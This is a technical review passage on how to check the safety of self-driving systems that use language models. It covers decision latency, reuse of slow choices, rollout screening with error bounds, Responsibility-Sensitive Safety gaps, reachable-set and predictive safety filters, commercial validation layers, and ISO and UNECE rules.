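With Astra, the car typically travelled about 4 metres between taking an image and starting the command based on it. Fable's commands usually ran out before the next one arrived, so the car stood still in between. The steering also responded more slowly when the car was stationary, taking a median of 4.0 seconds to reach 90% of a change, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was rolling. Fable's best attempt ended when it sent a gentle right turn 20 seconds after its last image, and the car turned too little. Only Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, and it took nearly five minutes. Delay was one of several causes of failure. Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, mostly because the model misjudged which side of a line of cones to drive on.

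### What a waiting simulator hides

Most simulators, including those used to test RIA and Jev-AD, pause the traffic while the system decides, so even a slow decision takes effect in the same scene the model analysed.

Pausing the simulator while a model decides can hide how slow the model is, as it did in Qiu and Schotten's tests. Each episode covered 20 seconds of driving, and DeepSeek-v4-flash took 20.3 seconds to make one decision. In the simulator it made 20 decisions per episode, averaged 81 km/h and never crashed. In real traffic, the 20 seconds would have passed before it made its first decision.

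A simulated test can include the model's computing delay without running in real time. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a method that measures how long the model takes, then advances the simulation by that amount while the car keeps its previous steering, throttle and brake settings. The new command takes effect only after this delay, as it would on a road.

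### Choosing early and reusing the choice

Steins;Gate Drive uses a slow language model without waiting for it at every step. The language model chooses a future ahead of time, and the car follows that choice for several seconds, as long as ordinary code confirms that it still fits the traffic.

The system first writes several futures for each available action. One assumes that the traffic behaves normally. Others assume that a particular neighbour causes trouble, for instance that the car ahead brakes hard or a car alongside cuts in. The rest add a general hazard, such as a blocked lane. A formula scores all the futures and produces a shortlist, and the language model picks one from it. Its reply must contain:

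- the action and how long it may remain in force
- conditions that must stay true, such as a gap of at least 12 metres ahead
- conditions that cancel the choice, such as a time to collision below 2 seconds
- a fallback action

At every step, code compares these conditions with the live traffic. It also computes a drift score, which rises when the gap or the time to collision is smaller than the chosen future predicted, or when the car is in a different lane. If the time has run out, the drift is too large or any condition fails, the system drops the choice, switches to a fallback and asks the language model for a new one. The permitted conditions cover the gap ahead, the time to collision and the drift, but not the gap behind, which matters most in a lane change.

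Qiu and Schotten measure the benefit as effective lag:

$$\text{effective lag} = T_{\text{choose}} + T_{\text{confirm}} - H_{\text{reuse}}$$

$T_{\text{choose}}$ is the time the language model takes to pick a future. $T_{\text{confirm}}$ is the time a second, shorter call to the language model takes to compare the stored choice with the current scene. $H_{\text{reuse}}$ is how long the choice may stay in use. When $H_{\text{reuse}}$ is zero, a choice lasts exactly as long as the calls take.

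With GPT-5.4 mini, the effective lag fell from +3.07 seconds to −0.01 as the reuse horizon grew from 1 to 4 seconds. The effective lag is the call time minus the horizon, so the calls took about 4 seconds at both the shortest and longest horizons.

| Reuse horizon | Effective lag | Time for both calls | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | +3.07 s | 4.07 s | 73.4 km/h |
| 2 s | +1.97 s | 3.97 s | 70.2 km/h |
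| 4 s | −0.01 s | 3.99 s | 68.7 km/h |
| 8 s | −3.98 s | 4.02 s | 67.1 km/h |
| 12 s | −7.79 s | 4.21 s | 50.0 km/h |

The calls took about 4 seconds at every horizon, so nearly all of the fall comes from subtracting a larger number. The measure helps decide how long a choice has to last, but a lag of zero does not mean the car reacts at once. On a moving car, a 4-second forecast that arrives after 4 seconds would describe a period that is already over. An 8-second horizon would leave about 4 usable seconds, but the forecast would have to be accurate much further ahead.

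Steins;Gate Drive relies heavily on its forecasts, even though they don't come from a learned world model. It computes them with hand-written kinematic rules: the car accelerates at a constant rate, and each troublesome neighbour or hazard worsens the gap and the time to collision by preset amounts. It also calls the language model a second time at every step, which would delay each step on a real car.

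The safety results don't show which design is safest, because every setting in the table had no collisions in ten episodes. All five language models also had none when they drove directly, without any stored choice. With only ten episodes, the true share of episodes with a collision could still be as high as 28%. Qiu and Schotten credit the conditions and the fallback with keeping the car safe, but they never tested the system with these switched off. They say they do not claim better safety than direct driving.

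### Slow choices and fast checks

*ROSE-Drive* (2026) applies reuse to existing driving models in CARLA and skips running the model on about 71% of steps. For one model, SimLingo, the average time per step fell from 539 to 281 milliseconds. For another, AutoMoT, the typical step became faster, but the average rose from 139 to 155 milliseconds because periodic calls to a vision-language model took much longer. The slowest steps matter for safety because a hazard can appear during any of them.

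*SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem in a camera-based driving system by running the slow and fast parts on separate processors. A large video model updates its prediction of the scene once a second, which takes 0.94 seconds. A small planner makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds of simulated time, using the latest finished prediction and the current camera images. Computing each decision takes 0.11 seconds, slightly longer than that interval. The predictions are between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds old when the planner uses them, so the researchers trained the video model to look 2 seconds ahead. When they hid the current images from the planner, its success rate in emergency-braking scenes in the CARLA simulator fell from 88% to 62%. In that test, the simulator waited for the planner's decisions but not for the video model.

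A screening system could divide the work in a similar way. The language model would choose a manoeuvre every few seconds. Several times a second, the world model would roll out that manoeuvre and a braking alternative, without waiting for the language model's next reply. The delay in the stopping formula would then be the time the rollouts take, a fraction of a second. Jev-AD's world model is already fast enough for this, as it takes 124 milliseconds for all its actions.

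RIA's published algorithm checks whether a collision ahead is imminent only after the language model answers. Traffic Manager can still brake in the meantime, but RIA's emergency rule has to wait for the model's reply from a remote server. The rule doesn't need that reply to detect the danger, so it could run continuously alongside the language model.

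## What does the design guarantee, and what would a stronger guarantee require?

Rollout screening can guarantee that the car won't collide within the horizon, but only under conditions that are hard to meet. Let $\hat{c}(t)$ be the clearance that the world model predicts at time $t$ under the chosen action, meaning the smallest gap between the car's body and any other road user's. Let $c(t)$ be the real clearance. Suppose the world model never overstates the clearance by more than $e$ metres during the horizon $H$. If the predicted clearance stays above $e$ throughout, then

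$$c(t) \;\ge\; \hat{c}(t) - e \;>\; 0 \qquad \text{for all } 0 \le t \le H$$

and the car hits nobody before the horizon ends. For example, if the closest predicted approach is 2.4 metres and $e$ is 1.5, the real gap never falls below 0.9 metres. The argument holds for any world model and however badly the language model reasons.

The proof takes one line, so the difficulty lies in its conditions:

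- The rollout has to start from the true positions and speeds and include everyone who could reach the car. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the world model predicts no clearance for that cyclist at all.
- The car has to do what the rollout showed. If the controller can end up $k$ metres away from the predicted path, the predicted clearance has to stay above $e + k$.
- The bound has to cover both vehicles. If the world model misplaces the car by 0.5 metres and its neighbour by 0.8, the clearance can be wrong by 1.3.
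- The bound has to hold between the steps of the rollout. Two vehicles closing at 20 metres per second get 2 metres closer in a tenth of a second, so a rollout with ten steps per second can overstate the closest approach by up to a metre.

Even then, the guarantee ends with the rollout. A car can keep 5 metres clear for one second and be unable to avoid a crash in the next. To extend the guarantee, the system has to check that a safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, will still be available when the rollout ends. At the next decision, it either finds a new action that also leaves a safe manoeuvre available or carries out the manoeuvre it has already checked. If the car is safe at one decision, it is then safe at the next, and so on for the whole drive.

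### RIA measured against these conditions

| Condition | Does RIA meet it? |
|---|---|
| Correct starting state | Yes in the tests, because the simulator supplies exact positions |
| Known limit $e$ on the error | No, the published errors are averages |
| Predicted clearance above $e$ | Only if RIA measures distance between bodies and $e$ is below 3 metres |
| Car does what the rollout showed | Not ensured, because Traffic Manager plans its own path |
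| Safe manoeuvre available at the end | Not checked |

A guarantee needs a limit on the error, which an average doesn't provide. RIA's position error after one second averages 0.85 metres, which by itself shows only that at most about 28% of these errors (0.85 / 3) are 3 metres or larger. The true share is probably far smaller, but Sun and colleagues don't report it. The errors could also be larger for the candidates that RIA picks, because choosing the best-looking rollout favours candidates that the model overrates.

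The argument also doesn't cover RIA's emergency braking, because it has no rollout. RIA's check, which Sun and colleagues call "safety verification", ranks a few options by predicted risk. This can be useful, but it isn't formal verification, which in control engineering means proving that a system meets a precise specification.

### Measuring the error with conformal prediction

One way to obtain $e$ would be to have the world model estimate its own uncertainty. However, the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes reliable uncertainty estimates for neural networks as still hard to produce.

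Conformal prediction avoids the problem by measuring past errors. The developer collects $n$ decisions that played no part in training and records the largest amount by which each rollout overstated the clearance. The developer then sorts these errors from smallest to largest and sets $e$ to the one at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 decisions and a failure rate of 1%, $e$ is the 990th smallest error. If the next decision comes from the same source as these 999, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it exceeds $e$ is therefore at most 10 in 1,000. This holds for any world model and any distribution of errors.

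The measurements also have to account for the selection step. If the developer records errors only for randomly chosen candidates, $e$ may be too small for the candidates the system tends to pick. The developer can solve this by recording the largest overstatement among all candidates at each decision, so that $e$ covers whichever one the system picks. Jev-AD's training simulations already cover every action, so Qu and colleagues could collect these errors easily.

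A 1% failure rate is an average over all decisions. Errors might almost never exceed $e$ on an empty road but often exceed it in dense merging traffic, where they matter most. Developers could calibrate $e$ separately for merging if they had enough merging data.

The rate also has to be very low, because a car makes many decisions. At two decisions per second, limiting errors above $e$ to one per 1,000 hours of driving would require a rate of 1 in 7.2 million. The method needs about 7.2 million calibration decisions to support that rate. Most of these errors would not cause a collision, because the car would usually have room to spare.

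Using $e$ changes how the car drives, which is a harder problem. Suppose a developer calibrates on a car that merges into small gaps, then adds the margin. The car now waits for larger gaps and more often reaches the end of the ramp at low speed, where other drivers may behave differently. Its decisions no longer come from the same source as the calibration data, so the calibration no longer guarantees the 1% figure.

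*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) raises a similar objection to validating cars in simulation. Even if a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving policy to within one in a billion, it may be wrong about a new policy. The new policy might do something odd once in 100 million cases and confuse human drivers, and the simulator may not model that confusion.

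Developers can recalibrate with the new policy and repeat this until $e$ settles. They would also have to recalibrate after changing the language model, the prompt or the list of candidates. They can also adjust $e$ while driving, raising it after each error that exceeds it and lowering it slowly otherwise. This can keep the long-run failure rate near its target as traffic changes, but failures can still occur at the most dangerous moments.

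### Assuming the worst about the car ahead

Instead of predicting what another driver will do, a system can assume the worst behaviour that is reasonably likely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, built Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) on this idea. For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\!\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\right)$$

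Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during its response time $\rho$ while accelerating at $a_{\text{acc}}$. The third term is the rear car's stopping distance when it then brakes at $a_{\text{brake}}$. The last is the front car's stopping distance if it brakes at $a_{\text{front}}$, the hardest braking the formula allows for.

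The table shows how much the gap depends on these values when both cars travel at 20 metres per second. The first row uses a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front.

| Change from the first row | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 instead of 4 | 22 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 57 m |
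| Response time of 2.2 seconds | 98 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65 m |

At this speed, the car covers the 40-metre gap in two seconds, which is the gap many driving instructors recommend. RIA's cost function treats every gap above 8 metres as equally safe at any speed. The 2.2-second row shows the effect of slow decisions, since GPT-6-luna took that long per decision with Jev-AD's world model.

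The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is also by induction. The gap must fall below $d_{\min}$ before a collision can happen. From that moment, the rear car must limit its acceleration during the response time and then brake at $a_{\text{brake}}$ or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. By the definition of $d_{\min}$, no collision happens while it does this. The situation is then safe again, and the argument repeats.

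*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal verification of the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. It analyses the two situations separately and assumes that a car must stop completely and change gear before reversing.

The guarantee holds only if the front car doesn't brake harder than $a_{\text{front}}$ or roll backwards. It also doesn't prevent every collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't ensure that nobody hits it. RSS is meant to ensure that the car doesn't cause an accident, and that there are no accidents if everyone follows the rules.

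A stronger guarantee requires larger gaps, especially when merging. If the same formula set the gap for cutting in, a car travelling at 10 metres per second would have to leave about 48 metres between itself and a car approaching from behind at 18 metres per second. Such gaps may be rare in dense traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the assumed values, because these values determine how often the assumptions fail and how well traffic flows.

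RSS could supply the end-of-horizon check that RIA lacks. The system would accept a rollout only if its final gap to the vehicle ahead, minus $e$, was at least $d_{\min}$ for the predicted speeds. It would also need a limit on the speed error. At 20 metres per second, with the values in the first row, an error of 0.6 metres per second makes the required gap about 1.5 metres too small if it overstates the speed of the vehicle ahead, and about 3.5 metres too small if it understates the car's own speed. RIA's speed errors are typically 0.3 to 0.6 metres per second, so they could matter more for this check than its position errors.

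### Checking whether a safe path exists

In a 2023 design that paired GPT-4 with model predictive control, Wang and colleagues represented each nearby vehicle's future position as an interval and assumed that the true position always lay inside it. The controller then searched for steering and acceleration that kept the car a minimum distance from the ends of each interval in the lane GPT-4 had chosen.

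This check is broader than RIA's because it searches all control sequences available to the car rather than a short list of candidates. But the researchers did not show that real drivers stay inside the intervals. The fallback braking rule also ignored the vehicle behind.

In a second experiment, their system completed every lane change in 17 episodes without a collision. With so few episodes, the true collision rate could still be about 16%. Without the fallback braking, the collision rate was 23.1%, which fits 3 collisions in 13 episodes. This suggests that the fallback helped, though a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

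The extra caution did not appear to slow the car. In the five-episode test, the car averaged 34.3 metres per second, compared with 31.9 for a language-model driver that used a simpler safety rule.

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies a stricter version of the idea to language-model decisions. A language model ranks three pairs of actions, such as "decelerate and stay in lane". The software translates each pair into a logical formula and computes the car's reachable set, which contains every state the car could reach while following the formula and staying out of space that other road users might occupy. If the set becomes empty before the horizon ends, the car has no safe way to carry out the pair, so the system tries the next one. If all three fail, it uses a fail-safe plan, such as braking to a stop.

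In one example, a car approaches a junction at 7.7 metres per second after a passenger asks it to drive faster. GPT-4o ranks accelerating into the right lane first, but the reachable set becomes empty after 2.4 seconds because the space the car could reach fully overlaps with the predicted position of the car ahead. Moving right at constant speed also fails, but slowing down in the current lane passes.

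When Lin and colleagues add German traffic rules to the check, even slowing down fails it. The car is already too close to the one ahead, so it can restore a safe distance only by braking abruptly, which another rule forbids, so the system uses the fail-safe plan.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how the system predicts other vehicles. In the highway-env simulator, Lin and colleagues compared constant-velocity prediction with worst-case sets, which contain every position another vehicle could reach under assumed limits. They ran each method 90 times, covering ten traffic situations three times in each of three settings. DiLu, an earlier language-model driver, uses another language model as its safety check.

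| System | Runs without a collision | Distance travelled | Time steps using the fail-safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 67 of 90 | 95–117 m | – |
| SanDRA, constant velocity | 72 of 90 | 94–114 m | 7% |
| SanDRA, constant velocity and traffic rules | 89 of 90 | 68–84 m | 25–26% |
| SanDRA, worst-case sets | 90 of 90 | 86–114 m | 4–8% |
| SanDRA, worst-case sets and traffic rules | 90 of 90 | 70–86 m | 26–27% |

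The ranges cover the three settings, and the distances include only runs without a collision. Worst-case sets prevented all 18 collisions that occurred with constant-velocity prediction, but the car travelled up to 12% less distance. Adding traffic rules reduced the distance much more, partly because the car started most runs too close to the one ahead and had to brake first.

Measuring only distance understates the drawbacks of the worst-case sets. When the check did not include traffic rules, the car complied with the rule against abrupt, unnecessary braking in only about half of the time steps. On a real road, such frequent abrupt braking could endanger the vehicles behind.

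The sets also grow quickly with the horizon. Lin and colleagues allowed other vehicles to accelerate at up to 12 metres per second squared. After 1.6 seconds, such a vehicle could be 15 metres from where constant-velocity prediction would place it, and after 3 seconds, 54 metres. With a long horizon, the sets would fill most of the road. The worst-case version looked 1.6 seconds ahead and the constant-velocity version 3 seconds, so comparing them varies both the horizon and the prediction method.

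The software deliberately makes the reachable set too large, so an empty set proves that an action is unsafe under the assumptions, but a non-empty set doesn't prove that a real car can follow the action safely. The software treats the car as a point with limited acceleration, so the set may contain states that the car cannot reach. A planner still has to find a drivable path inside it. In the highway-env tests, the system ran the simulator's own actions, with a stronger version of "slower" as the fail-safe. The 90 runs without a collision are therefore a good test result, but the proof alone doesn't guarantee them.

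The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to rank the actions. Checking all 12 combinations took longer than checking the top three but was still faster than the language model, so a system could check every action before the language model chooses.

### Keeping a fallback ready

SanDRA's fail-safe plan follows an older approach in control engineering. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine until the machine nears the edge of the region that a simpler, verified controller can handle. A monitor then switches to the simpler controller. This design is attractive for language models because nobody has to verify the complex controller.

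Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a predictive safety filter that recalculates its fallback at every step. Given a proposed control input $u_L$, the filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_L - u_0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \quad x_i \in \mathbb{X}, \quad x_N \in \mathcal{S}$$

The filter looks for the input $u_0$ that is closest to the proposal while still allowing a plan of $N$ steps to end safely. The function $f$ is the model of the machine, $\mathbb{X}$ contains the permitted states, and $\mathcal{S}$ is a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. If the proposal allows such a plan, the filter leaves the proposal unchanged. If the filter finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the previous one into $\mathcal{S}$, where the known controller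 takes over.

RIA checks which candidate looks safest over the next second, whereas the filter checks whether the car can still reach safety after taking the proposed action. The filter may therefore allow a bold action and reject a gentle one if only the bold one keeps safety within reach. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) describes an earlier version that is even closer to Simplex. It uses the learned input as long as a new backup plan exists and otherwise switches to the stored plan.

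The simplest version of the filter assumes a perfect model. A more realistic version assumes that the true path stays within a tube around the predicted one with a chosen probability, and it tightens the limits to keep the whole tube safe. The tube's width corresponds to $e$. Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum, which is much simpler than traffic, where other drivers react to the car.

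Wabersich and Zeilinger later warned in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that even minor deviations from the assumed model can make such a filter fail, because a small disturbance may leave the machine in a state from which no permitted plan exists. They add a second optimisation that steers the machine back to where the original filter works. This optimisation always has a solution because it allows limits to be broken, with a penalty for doing so. For example, a car that has drifted too close to another would still have a plan for restoring its distance.

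The terminal safe set is also hard to define for a car. Standing still is safe in a parking space but not in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing. For motorways, Lin and colleagues suggest ending each plan by handing over to a provably correct adaptive cruise controller. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) mentions the option of returning to an earlier safe state, but a car in moving traffic usually can't go back. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* reports that terminal sets are often hard to construct in practice, so engineers use sampling, backup controllers or limits that the system may break with a penalty.

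*Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) measures a filter's caution by the size of the region it accepts as safe and by how much it changes the proposed inputs. A simulated example in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* shows the trade-off. A car with a speed limit crosses hilly ground whose shape it has only partly learned. Its controller must satisfy

$$|v| + \beta\sigma \le v_{\max}$$

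where $v$ is the predicted speed, $\sigma$ its uncertainty and $\beta$ the size of the margin. With $\beta = 0$, the car broke the limit. Setting $\beta$ to 2 largely prevented this, but the car performed its task less well. Training data from the unfamiliar stretch then improved performance without any violations at the same $\beta$, because the uncertainty was smaller. Better prediction can therefore be valuable even when it prevents no additional collisions, because it allows smaller margins.

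### Checking traffic rules instead of motion

A system can also check whether an action is legal. *SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns rules from the California Driver Handbook into logical formulas, such as "a stop sign means stop or slow down". An image detector looks for signs and traffic lights, and a Markov logic network combines what it finds with the action a multimodal language model proposes. Each formula has a learned weight, and the network finds the most probable action given all of them. If that action differs from the proposed one, the system overrides the proposal and asks the language model for a new answer.

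This check doesn't predict any motion. In the Interstate 80 example, no sign or light forbids the lane change, so the rules would probably allow the car to move into the path of the vehicle approaching at 18 metres per second. SafeAuto does have a rule against accelerating at a red light, which RIA's cost lacks, so the two checks would work well together.

SafeAuto does not guarantee that the car obeys the law, because its rules are weighted and other evidence can outweigh them. If the system misses a sign, it also fails to apply the corresponding rule. Zhang and colleagues tested the system on recorded driving, where its actions could not affect the traffic.

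### Onboard checks in commercial systems

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a separate onboard validation layer to verify the trajectories that its generative driving model produces. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that turns sensor data into learned features and into explicit objects and road layouts. The explicit objects and layouts make it possible to check trajectories while the car is driving.

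Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer is itself partly learned. Waymo describes it as AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

It is unclear how independent the validation layer is. In the 2025 description, the World Decoder predicts other road users' behaviour, generates the car's trajectories and also produces signals for validating them. If the decoder fails to detect a pedestrian, both the trajectory and the signals used to check it could be wrong. Waymo does not say what other information the validation layer uses.

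Waymo gives vision-language models a smaller role than RIA gives its language model. Waymo's models provide hints about unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, but Waymo considers them too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says even the best AI models still hallucinate.

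Nvidia, which sells chips and software to carmakers, puts more emphasis on fixed rules. It says in *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that it combines Alpamayo, the driving model that AlpaSafe builds on, with independent safety checks. A company post republished by SelfDrivingCars360 describes these checks as deterministic, rule-based functions designed to stay within defined bounds. The same software layer includes automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring.

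Neither company's description gives an error limit, a safety margin or an end-of-horizon condition, so outsiders can't test the designs against the conditional argument. Waymo instead relies partly on its driving record, reporting less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That is strong evidence about the complete system, but it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes.

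Mileage alone also has limits as proof of safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated that demonstrating a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, 150 times Waymo's 200 million. In principle, a change to the planning software would restart the count.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address different parts of the problem. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design can't handle the situation, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. ISO 21448 applies, for example, if a world model wrongly predicts that the driver behind will brake. Developers following it identify the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce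 the resulting risk and search for unknown dangerous scenarios.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for an AI component, show that the data suit those requirements and assemble the evidence into a safety argument. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a maximum prediction error or requires a particular method such as RSS.

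The United Nations took a similar approach in its first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems, which its vehicle regulation forum adopted on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market.

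The proposal's other main requirements are a safety management system, monitoring after the vehicles enter service, and testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts relied more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

These rules concern the complete driving system, so a manufacturer has to work out what its onboard check must achieve. For rollout screening, the safety case could use the conditional argument directly. It would include $e$, how the developer measured it, the largest difference between planned and actual paths, and what the car does when no candidate passes. The draft guidance also covers the credibility of simulations, which matters here because a simulator that is accurate for one language model's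 driving may be less accurate for its successor's.

The monitoring requirement suits this design well. A second after each decision, the car can compare the chosen rollout with what its sensors observed, and the developer can use the differences to update $e$. But these records would cover only the actions the car took. If the world model wrongly marked a safe lane change as dangerous, the car would stay in its lane and the mistake would never appear in the data.
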